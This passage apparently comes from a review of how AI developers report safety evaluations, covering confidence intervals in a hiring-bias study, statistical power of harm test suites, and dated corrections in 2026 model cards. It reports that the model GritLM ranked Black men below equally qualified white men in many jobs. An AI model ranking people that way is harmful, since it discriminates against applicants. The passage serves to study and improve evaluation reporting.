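Wilson and colleagues also reanalysed one study to show what better reporting would look like. Their example shows how little an interval can cover. In the study, the language model GritLM ranked equally qualified applicants for many jobs. For each job, Wilson and colleagues compared how often the model selected white men and Black men, dividing the lower selection rate by the higher one. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a common rule of thumb in the United States treats anything below 0.8 as discriminatory.

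The average ratio was 0.763, with a 95% interval of 0.759 to 0.768, and 55% of the rankings fell below 0.8 (54% to 57%). These estimates are very precise, but no experiment established that 0.8 is the right threshold. With a threshold of 0.666, based on statistical significance, 21% of the rankings were discriminatory (20% to 22%). Wilson and colleagues therefore suggest reporting that the chance of harm is between about 20% and 57%. An auditor who only checked for confidence intervals would have approved a report with either narrow interval.

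Kaur reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result in them included both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. It is presumably the Claude 2 result described earlier, which counted prompts rather than responses. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the details for a separate paper, so nobody can yet check how the documents were chosen or what counted as a result. The newest document is well over a year old.

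Missing counts matter most when a developer claims an improvement, because a reader can't tell whether "half as many harmful responses" means a drop from 200 to 100 or from two to one. Kaur calculated the power of eight test suites to detect that a new model had halved a harm rate of 1%. The chance of a significant result was 23% with 520 prompts for each model and 59% with the largest suite's 2,100 prompts. Reaching the usual 80% would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

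These power figures depend on the assumed 1% rate. At an assumed rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough prompts. The figures are also for comparisons between models, which need far more data than setting an upper bound for one model.

### Model reports in 2026

By 2026 developers were reporting on much more capable models, and the weak points in their reports had shifted somewhat. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with a separate safety page, *Safety overview* (2026). *Safety overview* begins by stating that Astra is the first OpenAI model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It explains in ordinary language that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, "without a person guiding each step".

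This is a good way to present a verdict because readers learn what the label means, which capability it concerns and that OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use as a result. In an earlier post on its preparations, OpenAI had explained its safety framework's rule, under which meeting either of two conditions is enough. It had also said that a group of testers would get access to the most advanced cybersecurity features first, and that it was publishing before the release partly to be open about the remaining risks.

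The definition still doesn't give a decision rule. "Many well-protected systems" could mean five or fifty, and a reader can't tell which test results would have put the model just below the threshold. This vagueness does little harm here because OpenAI reached the more cautious verdict. It would matter much more in a report that placed a model below "Critical", because a reader would want to know how close the model came to that threshold.

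OpenAI changed its full system card after publication. The company had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On 22 September it added a note about this to the main text and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix (OpenAI, 2026). Dating the change and keeping it visible is good practice, but a reader who stops at the main text won't see the new results. Anyone who compares Astra with a later model will need them, because a difference between scores on two versions of a test may come from the test rather than the models.

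A week later OpenAI added another appendix, on always-on agents called dots that run on Astra. The model was the same, but an agent that works all day can do things that a chatbot answering single questions can't. OpenAI was right to add to the card rather than rely on the existing results for the new product. Whether the earlier tests cover the new use depends on what the evaluators tested, but readers can at least see from the dated entry when they need to check.

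Safeguards complicate the results in Anthropic's recent cards. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, covers one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If Fable scores badly on a biology test, the safeguards may have blocked its answers. A low score is evidence that the model lacks knowledge only if the evaluators tested it without them. A card should therefore answer STREAM's question about active safeguards beside each result. McCaslin and colleagues say that reporting only the results with safeguards on is a known way to make a model look less dangerous.

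Anthropic had already made similar errors in June in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it corrected two days after publication. Charts in three places were labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and the card listed maximum effort, rather than high effort, as the setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench. A customer relying on the wrong setting might have paid for more computation and got a worse result.

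Anthropic listed these corrections with a date at the front of the card, where readers of the earlier version could find them. One entry is less helpful because it doesn't identify the "minor error" that the company fixed in its description of a chart's results. Readers who had already used the first version would have to compare the two texts to find out whether the error affected them.

Reports are still weak on intervals. Arawjo, for example, points to an Anthropic caption that doesn't state the confidence level. Labelling intervals takes only a few words, as Google's report of Gemini 2.5 Pro results shows.
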